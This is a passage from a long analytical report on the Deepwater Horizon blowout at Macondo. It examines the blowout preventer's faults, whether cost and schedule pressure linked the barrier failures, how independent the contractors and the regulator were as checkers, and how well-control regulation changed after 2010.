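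The Board calls its conclusion "likely", which seems about right. The Board had better electrical evidence than Det Norske Veritas did when it wrote its report. But the video of the autoshear fits both accounts, because the device would have operated the same way whether or not the blades had already closed.

### Two faults that may have cancelled out

If the Board is right, a dead battery cancelled the effect of a wiring mistake and allowed the valve to open. The mistake would have kept the valve shut if the batteries had been charged. The dead battery would have done no harm with correct wiring, because the other coil would have opened the valve.

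This makes it hard to judge the BOP's maintenance by counting faults. Poor inspection could have left both the wiring and the battery in bad condition, so finding one fault would have been a reason to look for the other. Yet among valves wired this way, those with one dead battery are the ones that open. A common cause can make two faults more likely to occur together without making the barrier more likely to fail. (The blue pod had no such luck. Its faulty wiring drained the battery that both coils needed.)

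The electrical faults probably did not decide the outcome under either account. If the Board is right, the deadman worked despite them. If Det Norske Veritas is right, they may have delayed the blades until 22 April, but the pipe had already bent, so the blades would have trapped it on the 20th as well. In a third case, which neither inquiry favours, the pipe was still straight just after the explosion, the deadman failed, and the pipe bent later under its own weight. The faults would then matter much more, because a working deadman might have sealed the well that night.

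### Why nobody had found the faults

The crew tested the BOP every week. The blind shear ram had a low-pressure system for closing on an empty hole and a high-pressure system for cutting pipe, with a separate valve controlling each. Regulations required weekly tests of only the low-pressure system. Neither the regulations nor the industry's recommended practice called for testing the deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that crews had no way to check a deadman's condition, so they would discover a fault only when the deadman failed in an emergency.

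Testing the whole deadman might not have revealed the faults either. Any one of the four computers could complete the sequence, so a test would pass even if the other three had failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pod independently has a 10 percent chance of being dead. A test of the whole system would pass 99 percent of the time, but in about 18 percent of those passes only one pod would work, and the crew would wrongly believe it had a spare. Cameron's factory procedure avoided this by testing each computer separately, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither pod's wiring could have passed it.

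Transocean also had a chance to find the yellow pod's fault. Internal emails suggest that its staff had rebuilt the valve on the rig. The company's 2002 instructions for such work required them to power both coils together and check that the valve moved, which would have exposed the mistake. The Board found no record that anyone had done so. A second valve in the same pod had similar wiring.

The records are confusing even where a test did take place. A June 2009 report describes a test of the blue pod's deadman, but Kenney and colleagues found that the identification number in the report matched electronics that were in the yellow pod when the investigators received it. They could not date the last test of the blue pod's electronics. The June 2009 records also do not mention a check of the deadman's batteries.

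### Pipe the ram might not have cut

For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch drill pipe. Cameron's 2001 ratings listed the blind shear ram as able to cut this pipe, but the method Cameron published in 2007 indicated that it could not. Emails show that at least one senior Transocean supervisor on the rig knew of this limit. The ram had, however, cut such pipe once, in June 2003.

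Transocean's workaround was to cut thick pipe with the casing shear ram, then close the blind shear ram over the empty hole. The driller could do this manually, but the automatic deadman and autoshear systems could not. Transocean's manual required the blind shear ram to cut the heaviest pipe on the rig and seal the well in one operation. BP required a written risk assessment of any limit on what the ram could cut, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found none from either company.

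On 20 April the pipe in the BOP was 5½ inches across, so this weakness did not contribute to the blowout. But the ram could also fail to cut thinner pipe, because pressure in the well pushes back against the blades. The designers had assumed that the annular preventers would be open when the blades closed. The Board calculated that if the annular preventer had sealed at Macondo, the trapped pressure would probably have kept the ram from cutting even a perfectly centred pipe. Sealing the annular preventer, the crew's first response, could therefore have disabled the ram, their last resort, although they would then have needed it much less.

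### How the BOP's failures were connected

The blind shear ram is the clearest shared part. Once the pipe had moved aside, all five ways of triggering the ram had the same result, so they gave less protection than they appeared to. Within each pod, the 27-volt battery was also a shared part.

Weak testing was a common cause of the hidden faults in the two pods, or at least of the failure to find them. Neither the rules nor Transocean's practice required anyone to check the pods separately. Nobody established how or when the blue pod's wires came to be in that condition, so the evidence does not show that the same careless work damaged both pods. Det Norske Veritas recommended that the industry examine whether one event could disable several of a BOP's back-up controls.

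Much of what went wrong afterward followed from the crew's late detection of the kick. By the time they acted, the flow was strong enough to destroy the rubber of the annular preventer, and the riser held enough gas to blow up the rig. The explosion then cut the cables that the emergency disconnect needed. If the crew had acted at 9:30, the well would have been easier to control with the same equipment.

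Effective compression complicates this a little. If the Board is right, sealing the well with a pipe ram helped prevent the blades from cutting the pipe, and this could happen again even after a prompt response. Crews following either BP's or Transocean's manual would close an annular preventer first and then switch to a pipe ram, which can bend the pipe across the blades. The bent pipe mattered at Macondo because an explosion followed, but a crew that shuts in a kick early doesn't normally need to cut the pipe.

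People on the rig and in Houston could accept a plan with only one closed barrier because they counted the open BOP as a second. When Transocean assessed the rig's risks in 2003, it listed the BOP's duplicate controls among the safeguards against a blowout and judged the safeguards adequate. Nobody seems to have asked whether both control pods worked, or how much of the BOP's protection depended on a crew that might already think the well was sealed.

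The maintenance faults arose separately from the problems with the cement and the pressure test. The Board concluded that the emergency systems were defective before the BOP reached the Macondo wellhead, so BP's late changes to this well cannot have caused the faults. The lowest pipe ram, however, had been turned upside down to save time. It served as a test ram, holding pressure from above so that the crew could test the rest of the BOP more quickly. In that position it could not hold back a blowout, which left two pipe rams for emergencies instead of three. The loss seems not to have mattered on 20 April, since another pipe ram sealed, and Det Norske Veritas found no evidence that changes to the stack had kept the blind shear ram from closing.

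## Whether cost and schedule pressure was a common cause

By 9 April 2010 the Macondo well was 54 days behind schedule and $60 million over budget, an overrun of 60 to 70 percent. Each extra day cost BP about $1 million, so lost time could account for most of the overrun. The Deepwater Horizon was also due at a well called Nile and then at one called Kaskida, where BP had to start drilling by 16 May or risk losing the lease. These figures come from the 2014 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

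The argument that this pressure connected the failures has four steps:

1. One decision process affected every barrier and check.
2. That process favoured options that saved time, and nobody weighed the risk they added.
3. Those options made each barrier and check more likely to fail.
4. The failures were therefore correlated, and more barriers under the same process would have added less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

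The evidence that cost and schedule pressure contributed to the failures is fairly good for the cement and the checks on it, mixed for the people watching the well, and poor for the blowout preventer.

### Nine decisions that added risk

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill listed nine decisions that added risk at Macondo, and judged that each had a less risky alternative. The Commission did not sort the decisions by what each one weakened, but that is fairly clear from how the well worked.

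| Decision | What it weakened | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | Cement | Yes | BP onshore |
| Not waiting for the foam test or redesigning the cement | Cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP, onshore |
| Not running a log of the cement | Check on the cement | Yes | BP onshore |
| Using leftover fluid as spacer | Negative pressure test | Yes | BP onshore |
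| Removing mud from the riser before setting the upper plug | Number of barriers | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Setting the upper plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Mud | Unclear | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval |
| Not installing more barriers during abandonment | Number of barriers | Yes | BP onshore |
| Not investigating the odd test readings further | Negative pressure test | Yes | BP, perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
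| Bypassing the pits and doing other work at the same time | Watch for inflow | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP, on the rig |

Seven of the nine decisions saved time. BP's onshore staff made six of the nine alone, and BP took part, or may have taken part, in the other three.

"BP onshore" was a small group. The court found that John Guide, who led the wells team, decided to go ahead with the cement job after the trouble with the float valves, to use six centralizers and to skip the log. He discussed some of these decisions with others first and made some more or less on his own. He also settled on a single negative pressure test. One manager's judgement therefore affected the cement, one check on it and the plan for another. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing a single decision process.

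The Commission's list is weaker evidence that the process favoured speed. The Commission presented the nine decisions as examples of ones that increased risk while potentially saving time, so most of them would naturally have saved time. A fair count would also include decisions that added time. BP had the crew do a full circulation of mud on 16 April, and Don Vidrine, the well site leader, insisted on another pressure test when his colleagues were ready to move on. BP also spent five days measuring the reservoir, at a cost of roughly $5 million in rig time, so it was evidently willing to pay for delay when it wanted the information.

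### The missing evidence on the BOP

None of the nine decisions concerns the BOP, which, as the Chemical Safety Board found, already had its electrical faults when it reached Macondo.

A more general pressure to save rig time may have affected the BOP earlier, for example when the test ram took the place of a third working pipe ram. Holand and Awan (2012), in *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks*, a study for the US offshore safety regulator, concluded that a test ram saves rig time but makes the BOP less likely to close a well. They also found that a BOP failure caused an average of 86 hours of lost time, which would cost about $3.6 million at Macondo's rate. That is a strong incentive not to look for faults, but nothing in the ruling or the Commission's account shows that Transocean's staff skipped an inspection to save money, and the test ram seems not to have mattered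 on 20 April.

The district court and the Chemical Safety Board also disagreed about why the BOP failed. The court found that poor maintenance had kept the deadman, the automatic emergency system, from closing the blades on 20 April, and that they would otherwise have sealed the well. If so, the last barrier failed for a reason unrelated to BP's schedule that month. The Board thought that the crew, believing the well was sealed, had responded late, and that the deadman had then worked but closed the blades on bent pipe. The BOP's failure would then be connected to the earlier ones, but mostly through a cascade. On either account, the schedule at Macondo was not a common cause that directly weakened the BOP.

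### Whether anyone weighed the risk

BP's procedures for reviewing risk covered the early decisions better than the late ones, which were made when BP was furthest behind schedule. According to the National Commission, other engineers reviewed the initial design of a well, and later design changes went through a formal process called management of change. Changes to drilling procedures in the last days and weeks typically got neither kind of review. The Commission found no sign that any of the nine decisions had gone through a systematic risk analysis.

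BP's engineers considered risk. The court found that they had thoroughly debated the long string of casing, and Guide had a real engineering concern about the extra centralizers. Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, wrote that "Guide is right on the risk/reward equation," but nobody seems to have calculated how the risk compared with the reward.

A rough cost-benefit calculation for the cement log would have been simple. The log would have cost about $460,000, including $128,000 in fees and about eight hours of rig time. The Commission put BP's costs from the blowout at tens of billions of dollars. At the low end, taken here as $20 billion, the log was worth running if it reduced the probability of such a disaster by more than one in 43,000. If BP had also waited 48 hours for the cement to harden, so that the log was reliable, the threshold would have been about one in 8,100. BP could not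 have known the exact cost of a blowout in advance, and a log might have missed the leak. But doing the calculation would have required BP to ask how likely the cement was to fail, and Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone there had asked this.

BP also showed signs of haste before the cement job. The well took a kick on 8 March, and the court concluded that BP had been drilling faster than its geologists could analyse the data, ignoring the data it had, or both. One BP geologist wrote afterwards that "drilling like a bat out of hell" in such a well was perhaps unwise. Another described a "we can get away with this" attitude and a real push to make progress. These emails are useful because BP's staff wrote them before the blowout, without knowing that a disaster would follow. However, they are about drilling and do not show that the same attitude governed the cement job.

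The time BP saved was small compared with the delay it already had. By Guide's estimate, fitting the extra centralizers would have taken 10 hours. The full circulation before cementing would have taken up to 12 hours, and the log 8. Together that is up to 30 hours, worth about $1.25 million, or 2 percent of the overrun. Savings this small are easier to explain if people did not think each quicker option was dangerous than if they knowingly endangered the well.

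### What the court and the Commission said about motive

The National Commission wrote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it cost less. Its Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said much the same in November 2010. BP welcomed the Commission's findings and said they showed the accident had "multiple causes, involving multiple companies", according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. Transocean replied that BP's engineers had directed the procedures in the final hours.

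The district court took a harsher view of BP. It listed eight negligent acts by the company that had caused the blowout, and called three of them profit-driven:

- drilling the last 100 feet of the well with little or no margin between the pressure of the mud and the strength of the rock;
- skipping the cement log;
- using the leftover fluid as spacer.

In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Judge Barbier described a series of decisions as "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money".

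The evidence of a financial motive is stronger for some of these decisions than for others. BP used the leftover fluid to avoid disposing of it, and there was no engineering reason to prefer it. The motive for not running the log is less clear, because most operators would not have run one at that stage. Drilling the last 100 feet took extra time. BP wanted to get through the whole reservoir so that it could measure the oil and later produce it, which was a commercial motive but had little to do with the schedule. The judge found the choice of a long string reasonable, with its lower cost only one of several factors.

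The court based its finding of gross negligence first on a single act, the misreading of the negative pressure test, which it did not attribute to saving money. According to the court, Mark Hafle, the BP engineer in Houston, told Vidrine by phone that evening that the test could not be considered successful with such inconsistent pressures. (The Chief Counsel's account of the call is milder.) The call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose above the BOP, and neither man ordered a new test. The court also held, as a separate ground, that BP's negligent acts together amounted to gross negligence.

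The court also found that BP had acted recklessly. Legally, a person can be reckless without knowingly accepting a danger, if they have facts that would alert a reasonable person to it and fail to see what those facts mean. The judge thought BP's conduct deserved punitive damages, but he could not award them under his circuit's rules, partly because the recklessness had not come from corporate policy. In November 2014, the court denied BP's motion to change the findings or hold a new trial.

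The judge gave BP 67 percent of the fault, Transocean 30 percent and Halliburton 3 percent. BP's share was the largest because it had made its mistakes over a longer period, with time to consider them, while Transocean's crew had to react quickly. He also found that BP "had a hand in most" of Transocean's failures. For example, BP had probably led the crew to think the well was safe by accepting the pressure test. The judge called Halliburton's conduct over its unstable cement egregious, but he gave it a small share, for its part in missing the kick, because he did not think the cement had caused the blowout.

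The Commission and the court therefore disagreed less than their wording suggests. The Commission declined to say that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. The court said that certain choices were made for financial reasons, which can be true even if no one knowingly made that trade. Where they do differ, the court had the advantage of a two-month trial in which the companies contested one another's evidence.

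### How pressure can work without a conscious trade

Schedule pressure can be a common cause of several bad decisions even if nobody chose to be careless, just as one manager's tiredness can be.

People at Macondo could estimate the cost of a delay much more easily than the risk of a blowout. Guide could say that the centralizers would take ten hours, and everyone knew roughly what an hour cost, but nobody had a comparable figure for the added risk. In such a discussion, the burden of proof falls mostly on whoever wants to spend more time. A team that has many such discussions will tend to favor speed, even if every member would refuse to risk a life to save a day of rig time.

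The common cause, if there was one, was probably cost and schedule pressure combined with poor review of decisions. Proper review would have kept the pressure from biasing decisions toward saving time. Without the pressure, poor review would have let through mistakes that wasted time as well as mistakes that saved it. The National Commission similarly warned that, without strict policies, financial pressure would "systematically bias decisionmaking".

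If rig time and waste disposal had been free, BP would probably have waited for the foam test and run the log, and it would have had no reason to use the leftover fluid. The crew could have finished removing the mud before preparing to clean the pits. But Guide might still have refused the extra centralizers, because he feared they would jam the casing, and the engineers would still have pumped the cement slowly to protect the rock.

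The pressure test is the hardest failure to attribute to cost and schedule pressure. Repeating it would have taken perhaps three hours and cost about $125,000, and a less hurried crew might have done so. But the crew had already spent about three hours on the test, and nobody told investigators that they had accepted the result to save time. The crew seem to have believed the "bladder effect" explanation for the readings, or at least to have stopped arguing about it. Even if rig time had been free, they still would not have known what the readings meant.

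### Whether the decisions made failure more likely

Whether the hasty decision not to wait for a cement test contributed to the blowout depends on why the cement failed. Bartlit's team thought the foamed cement was very likely unstable, which would make the failure to wait important. The court agreed that the cement was unstable but found that this did not cause the blowout. It concluded that the casing had broken near the bottom while the crew was trying to close the float valves, and that the cement had gone through the break to the wrong place.

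The court traced the break to the last 100 feet of drilling, which left the rock fragile and the hole full of debris. The debris compromised the casing. Adam Bourgoyne, an expert witness for BP, objected that the crew had finished drilling days before the blowout without a disaster. The judge thought this had some merit but sided with the government's expert, Alan Huffman, who had called the drilling "totally unsafe".

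Each account includes a different questionable decision that favoured BP's commercial interest. This makes the general claim about pressure a little more secure than either account of the cement. However, the two accounts together do not prove that both the foam and the extra drilling were causes.

The links between cost and schedule pressure and the checks are more direct. BP skipped the cement log, so the log could not detect any fault. The court found that the leftover fluid caused the false reading on the kill line, while Bartlit's team left open other explanations, such as a closed valve. The extra work on the rig made the pit volumes hard to follow, but it does not explain why the crew did not do a flow check at 9:30 p.m.

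Commercial pressure therefore probably weakened the cement, removed one check on it, and made two others harder to carry out. In the invented example of the hurried company, whether the common cause mattered much depended on the size of this effect, which no one has measured at Macondo.

### What one accident can show

A serious objection to drawing any conclusion from Macondo is that people studied the well because its barriers had all failed. Given enough wells, each protected by several independent barriers, all the barriers on one well will eventually fail together by chance, and investigators will study that well. They will find several failures there whether or not the failures were related.

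Under the standard definition, every blowout is a joint failure of barriers. *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II* (Holand, 2017) uses a database kept by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which classes an incident as a blowout only if all the planned technical barriers, or the attempts to activate them, have failed. If the barriers on the well stop the flow, SINTEF classes the incident as a well release.

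At the invented company from the earlier section, all three barriers failed on one job in 1,250, compared with one in 41,000 if the failures had been independent. An inspector who picked one job at random and found that all three had failed would have good evidence of a connection, because that result is 33 times as likely under the common cause as under independence.

But suppose the inspector hears only that a disaster has happened somewhere among 50,000 jobs. The chance of at least one disaster is about 70 percent if failures are independent, and with the common cause it is practically certain. The news is only 1.4 times as likely under the common cause, so it is very weak evidence for it. The number of disasters would be much stronger evidence, because the inspector should expect about one if failures are independent and about 40 if they are not. To make that comparison, though, the inspector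 needs to know how often each barrier fails on its own.

The objection also applies to the search for bad decisions. Investigators searched months of BP's emails for choices that had increased the risk, but they did not do the same for a well that had been abandoned safely. Perhaps other late and expensive wells had just as many hasty decisions without an accident. If so, the nine decisions would still have added risk, but they would be a poor guide to which wells blow out.

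This objection defeats any argument that the barriers must have been connected because they failed on the same day, but it has less force against a mechanism that investigators have traced. The leftover fluid was in the well during the pressure test, the log was not run, and the crew sent the returning fluid past the pits. Those facts would have weakened the checks even if the cement had held and there had been no blowout. Tracing them can show that a connection existed, but measuring its size would take records from many wells.

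### What the records of other wells allow

Three of the US regulator's staff published the most relevant count of blowouts three years before Macondo, in Drilling Contractor's *Absence of fatalities in blowouts encouraging in MMS study of OCS incidents* (2007). In federal waters between 1992 and 2006, companies drilled 15,077 oil and gas wells and had 39 blowouts while drilling, or one for every 387 wells, compared with one for every 246 from 1971 to 1991. In water more than 1,000 feet deep, there were five blowouts in 2,493 wells, or one in 499. With so few blowouts, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about one in 210 to one in 1,500.

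Cementing problems contributed to 18 of the 39 blowouts, and investigators identified more than one contributing factor in just over half. A blowout usually takes more than one thing going wrong, so even independent problems would turn up together in a list of blowouts, and this overlap isn't evidence that the factors are correlated. Most of these events were unlike Macondo. About half involved shallow gas, which a crew can encounter before it has installed a BOP. All but one of the cementing cases were in less than 400 feet of water, and only one person died in the 39 blowouts.

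Records of kicks are a better source because they include the occasions when the defences worked. Holand and Awan found 81 kicks in 259 wells drilled in deep Gulf waters between 2007 and 2009, about one for every three wells. A similar study of wells from 1997 and 1998 had found 48 kicks in 83 wells. Dividing the regulator's blowout rate for deep water by these kick rates suggests that between one kick in 160 and one in 290 became a blowout. This estimate is very rough, since the studies cover different years and depths and only the regulator counted shallow gas. But it suggests that crews and BOPs stop nearly all kicks from becoming blowouts.

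Testing independence would require separate figures for how often crews miss a kick and how often the BOP fails to close. Holand and Awan modeled the BOP by combining the failure rates of its parts, but they assumed that the crew would notice the kick in reasonable time. Holand later studied incidents around the world and found that most losses of control during drilling and similar work happened because people noticed kicks too late, according to *Early kick detection identified as key*, from BSEE, one of the agencies that replaced the old regulator. Because the model leaves out late detection, it cannot show whether a BOP is more likely to fail when the crew is late, as happened at Macondo.

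The same records do allow a calculation for the two control pods inside a BOP. Holand and Awan compared their data with two earlier studies, covering 22,256 days of service in all. While the BOP was acting as a barrier, crews lost all functions of one pod 20 times and lost control of the whole BOP seven times. If the pods failed independently and a lost pod stayed out of use for a week, the second pod should have failed during one of those weeks only about 0.06 times over the whole period. The seven recorded losses of control are more than 100 times that number.

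Most of the seven come from the oldest study, and a single shared part may have caused some of them. Even so, this is much better evidence of dependence than one accident, because nobody chose these wells for having blown out. However, it covers only similar parts inside one barrier and includes no information about the schedule.

These studies include no comparable count for cement and the people checking it. Only two of the 81 kicks came from leaks through cement. At that rate, collecting 100 such kicks would take about 13,000 wells, nearly as many as the industry drilled in federal waters in 15 years. Crews may catch other leaks before they become kicks, and those would help if companies reported them. Holand and Awan invited the whole industry to support their study, but only the regulator and the Italian oil company Eni did. One operator and one drilling contractor supplied data when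 asked.

Even with more data, the effect of schedule pressure would be difficult to isolate. Fragile rock delays a well and also makes it harder to cement, so wells that are behind schedule could have more cement failures even if their crews aren't rushing. Geology complicates simpler comparisons too. Holand and Kleiner's *Comparison between Kick Occurrences in the Gulf of Mexico and Offshore Norway* examines natural and man-made reasons for the higher number of kicks in the Gulf. In Safety+Health's *Early kick detection may prevent loss of oil and gas well control*, Holand mentions reservoir pressure, thick salt layers and narrower drilling margins, along with different drilling procedures. A fair test of schedule pressure would have to compare late and on-schedule wells in similar rock.

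Engineers could model these failures with a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each failure depends on other conditions, such as weak rock or a late schedule. The network would calculate how much those conditions raise the risk of a joint failure. But the engineers would first need to know how likely the cement is to fail, or a crew to misread a test, with and without schedule pressure. These records do not contain those probabilities, so the results would mostly reflect the engineers' guesses.

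### Whether another barrier would have helped

If the same process weakens every barrier, adding one more brings less protection than its own failure rate suggests. Macondo offers some direct evidence for this. BP's rules required two barriers, but its engineers' plan left only one in the casing at the most dangerous moment. This differs slightly from what the mathematics would suggest, because the second barrier was not yet installed, rather than installed and failing under pressure.

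The National Commission noted that BP could have set a mechanical plug, which works equally well in mud or seawater, before removing the mud from the riser. The plug would not have depended on the foamed cement or the centralizers, and might well have held. The problem was that the engineers postponed setting it. If a rule had required a third barrier, the same engineers might have postponed that one too.

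An analyst who multiplied the failure rates in BP's rules would have overestimated the protection, mainly by counting a barrier that was not there. Requiring more barriers would have helped only if someone outside that team could have stopped the crew from removing the mud before the barriers were in place.

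## Whether separate companies and a regulator supplied independence

Three organisations outside BP could have stopped the work at Macondo, which suggests a good deal of independent checking. Halliburton could have declined to pump the cement, Transocean's crew could have shut the well, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS) could have rejected the abandonment plan.

How independent a company or the regulator was as a checker depends on who paid it, what it knew, whether it could stop the work, and whether it relied on BP's assumptions.

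| | Halliburton | Transocean | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid it | BP | BP | The government, for which it also collected money from BP |
| What it knew | Its own foam tests, but BP's late decisions only second-hand | The pressure readings, but little about the risks of the cement | Mostly what BP put in its applications |
| Could it stop the work? | Yes, by refusing to pump | Yes, by shutting in the well | Yes, by refusing the permit |
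| Did it rely on BP's assumptions? | Partly | Mostly, though the "bladder effect" apparently came from its own men | Yes |

All three had the power to stop the work. They mostly lacked information, or a reason to doubt what BP already believed.

### Halliburton

Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cement engineer, relied on BP for much of the input to his simulations. A BP expert corrected his inputs for the long string of casing. The corrections may well have been right, but they meant that BP was supplying the assumptions for a check on its own design.

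On the centralizers, Gagliano did act as an independent check, but BP overruled him and his company went ahead and pumped the cement.

The foam tests were a different kind of failure, because Halliburton knew more than BP did and didn't need BP's permission to read its own results or redesign the cement. Fred Bartlit's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that Halliburton had apparently done little to supervise its key cementing staff and had not meaningfully reviewed the data. A wish to keep BP happy might explain this, but so might neglect, and Halliburton declined to give the team its management documents. Halliburton was also testing its own product, so a failed test meant more work for it.

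Joseph Keith, the mudlogger from Halliburton's subsidiary Sperry, didn't work for the drillers, but he relied on them to tell him where they were sending the fluid, and they didn't.

### Transocean

BP's concern with speed reached Transocean's crew, although the rental terms should have made them more independent of BP's schedule than BP's own staff. BP paid about $533,000 a day for the Deepwater Horizon, so a slow well did not in itself cost Transocean money. But Bartlit's team describes how BP told the crew each day how long every task should take, then recorded the actual times and compared them with the fastest on record.

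The mistaken interpretation of the pressure test seems to have passed from the contractor to the operator. BP's well site leaders accepted the bladder effect explanation from a Transocean toolpusher who, as Bartlit's team noted, had no more training in the test than they had. The two companies had separate payrolls and managers, but their men discussed the test in the same cabin and persuaded each other of the same conclusion.

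Pat O'Bryan, BP's head of drilling and completions in the Gulf, and David Sims, John Guide's supervisor, were visiting the rig during the test and might have interrupted that conversation. Both were engineers, but nobody asked them about the readings. After the blowout, when someone forwarded him the email in which Bob Kaluza defended the bladder effect, O'Bryan replied with several lines of question marks. Bartlit's team thought events would probably have gone differently if O'Bryan had heard the theory on 20 April. The team believed BP's managers when they said they would have caught the error, although the managers had an interest in saying so.

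For this mistake, then, a BP executive elsewhere on the rig would have been a more independent checker than the Transocean men in the drill shack. But he was not independent of the schedule, since he had recently asked BP's Gulf managers to explain their poor performance. A separate company may be independent of one source of error but not another.

A contractor with rigs around the world can also know things that the operator does not. Transocean's near miss in the North Sea had led to 11.2 days of extra work and cost the company more than £5 million. Transocean issued a detailed advisory about the incident on 14 April, six days before the blowout, but never passed the lesson on to BP.

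BP and Transocean had discussed getting outside help. After the kick in March, Guide asked Paul Johnson, Transocean's rig manager, how to make the crew more alert to hazards. Johnson asked people on the rig and reported that nobody could think of anything they weren't already doing. He wrote that they might need "a new perspective" from someone outside the industry.

### The Minerals Management Service

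For nearly 30 years, MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and enforced safety on their rigs. Those duties gave it a reason to want drilling to go ahead. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026), the Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with energy company employees. But those MMS employees dealt with royalties rather than safety, so the scandal is poor evidence about the people who reviewed wells.

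MMS's approval of the abandonment plan is more relevant. On 16 April BP asked to set its upper cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet, and MMS agreed in under 90 minutes.

MMS approved BP's request quickly, though the review was not necessarily careless. The request seemed to be about the depth of a plug, but it also determined how much mud the crew would remove while the bottom cement was the only barrier in the casing. Halliburton had not yet pumped that cement, so no one could have told MMS whether the job had gone well. The approval also did not require BP to report back once it knew.

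MMS also had no rule that required a negative pressure test, specified how to run one, or defined a pass. BP put a test in its plan anyway, but the reviewer had no standard to judge it against. Unfortunately, the permit was probably one reason Don Vidrine moved the test to the kill line.

MMS inspectors also visited the rig, but during one inspection they failed to notice that the blowout preventer (BOP) lacked its required certification. The regulator had come to share the companies' belief that the rig was in safe working order, instead of testing that belief. Bartlit's team found that BP, Transocean and the government all held it.

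The timing of the reviews left another gap. BP's own reviews were rigorous before drilling and weak afterwards, when BP made almost all the decisions that Bartlit's team criticised. MMS likewise approved the main plan and permit in 2009, then dealt with BP's riskiest late change in an hour and a half. Reviewers who check the same early stage closely and the same later stage lightly will tend to miss the same mistakes, even if they never speak to each other.

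### What changed after 2010

The Interior Department dismantled MMS and divided its work among three agencies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety, and a third office collected revenue. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, writes that the purpose was to stop one agency from both promoting and policing offshore drilling.

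The split dealt with the conflict of duties but did not by itself address the missing rules or the regulator's dependence on what operators chose to disclose. The department began to address those in October 2010, when it required negative pressure tests on wells like Macondo and independent third-party verification that a BOP's blades could cut the drill pipe in use. Such verification might have exposed the doubts about whether the Deepwater Horizon's blades could cut its thickest pipe, but it would not have helped with pipe that had bent out of the blades' reach.

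The department also made safety and environmental management systems (SEMS) mandatory. Each operator had to set out how it identified hazards and controlled changes to its plans. A 2013 revision gave every worker authority to stop dangerous work and required an accredited outside auditor to lead regular audits.

BP's experience before the blowout suggests that an audit can find weaknesses in a management system but can't ensure that they are fixed in time. BP had such a system, and an outside auditor might have spotted that its process for managing changes did not cover drilling procedures. But BP's own reviewers had already reported in 2008 that its Gulf engineers did not fully understand the major hazards, and the improved procedures came too late for Macondo. In its regulatory agenda, BSEE (2025) listed a planned rule to update the audit requirements.

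Operators hire and pay both the SEMS auditors and the companies that verify BOPs. These checkers probably know more about the equipment than a government inspector would, but they could lose business if they displease the operator (outside evaluation of AI models raises the same difficulty). How reliable their checks are therefore depends largely on whether the regulator looks at who they are and what they find.

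### The Well Control Rule

BSEE consolidated most of its requirements for BOPs and well control in the Well Control Rule of April 2016, which also tightened the requirements for well design, cementing and real-time monitoring. At Macondo, BP had a room in Houston with screens showing live data from the well, but no policy requiring anyone to watch them. Someone watching there would have seen the readings without hearing the conversation in the drill shack, and so might have interpreted them independently.

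The rule has since changed with each administration. In May 2019 BSEE kept most of it but revised some requirements on well design, cementing, BOPs and real-time monitoring. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) presented the revisions as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. Environmental groups sued, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. BSEE had by then also granted 1,700 waivers from the rule, according to press reports cited in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

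Announcing another revision in August 2023, BSEE said that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions". It cited new incident data on BOPs, so the change of mind wasn't purely political. Among other things, operators now had to:

- report BOP failures directly to BSEE as well as to a designated third party, and start investigating within 90 days;
- send BSEE the qualifications of their third-party verifiers with each permit application;
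- send BSEE the results of a BOP test within 72 hours if it could not witness the test.

These requirements, listed among several others in Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, gave the regulator information it could use to verify the checkers' work.

BSEE proposed to relax two of them in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Operators would have 120 days to start investigating a BOP failure. They would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if a third party was collecting them. They would keep their verifiers' qualifications on file and produce them only on request. BSEE argues that it would still have access to the information, and that the longer deadline would spare operators from bringing a BOP to the surface early.

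BSEE estimates that the proposed changes would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, less than BP paid to rent the Deepwater Horizon for one day. The loss of safety could also be small if BSEE often asks to see the verifiers' qualifications, but if it rarely asks, operators will choose their own verifiers without outside review. Comments closed on 25 March 2026, and no final rule seems to have followed by early October.

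### The safety case in Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway put more of the burden of proof on the companies. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain moved offshore safety from the energy ministry to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator. It also introduced the safety case, a document in which the company in charge of an installation identifies how a major accident could happen and argues that its precautions are good enough. For a mobile drilling rig, that company is the rig's owner. The company may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted the safety case.

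Norway similarly sets goals and leaves companies to show how they will meet them, though it does not require a single document like Britain's. It gave offshore safety its own agency in 2004, separate from the one that manages its oil resources.

The regulations did not mention a negative pressure test, so an inspector checking compliance had nothing to enforce. Under a safety case, which requires the operator to argue that its plan is safe, a regulator could have asked how the crew would know whether the cement was leaking and what they would do if they could not tell. BP's engineers had not written down an answer to either question.

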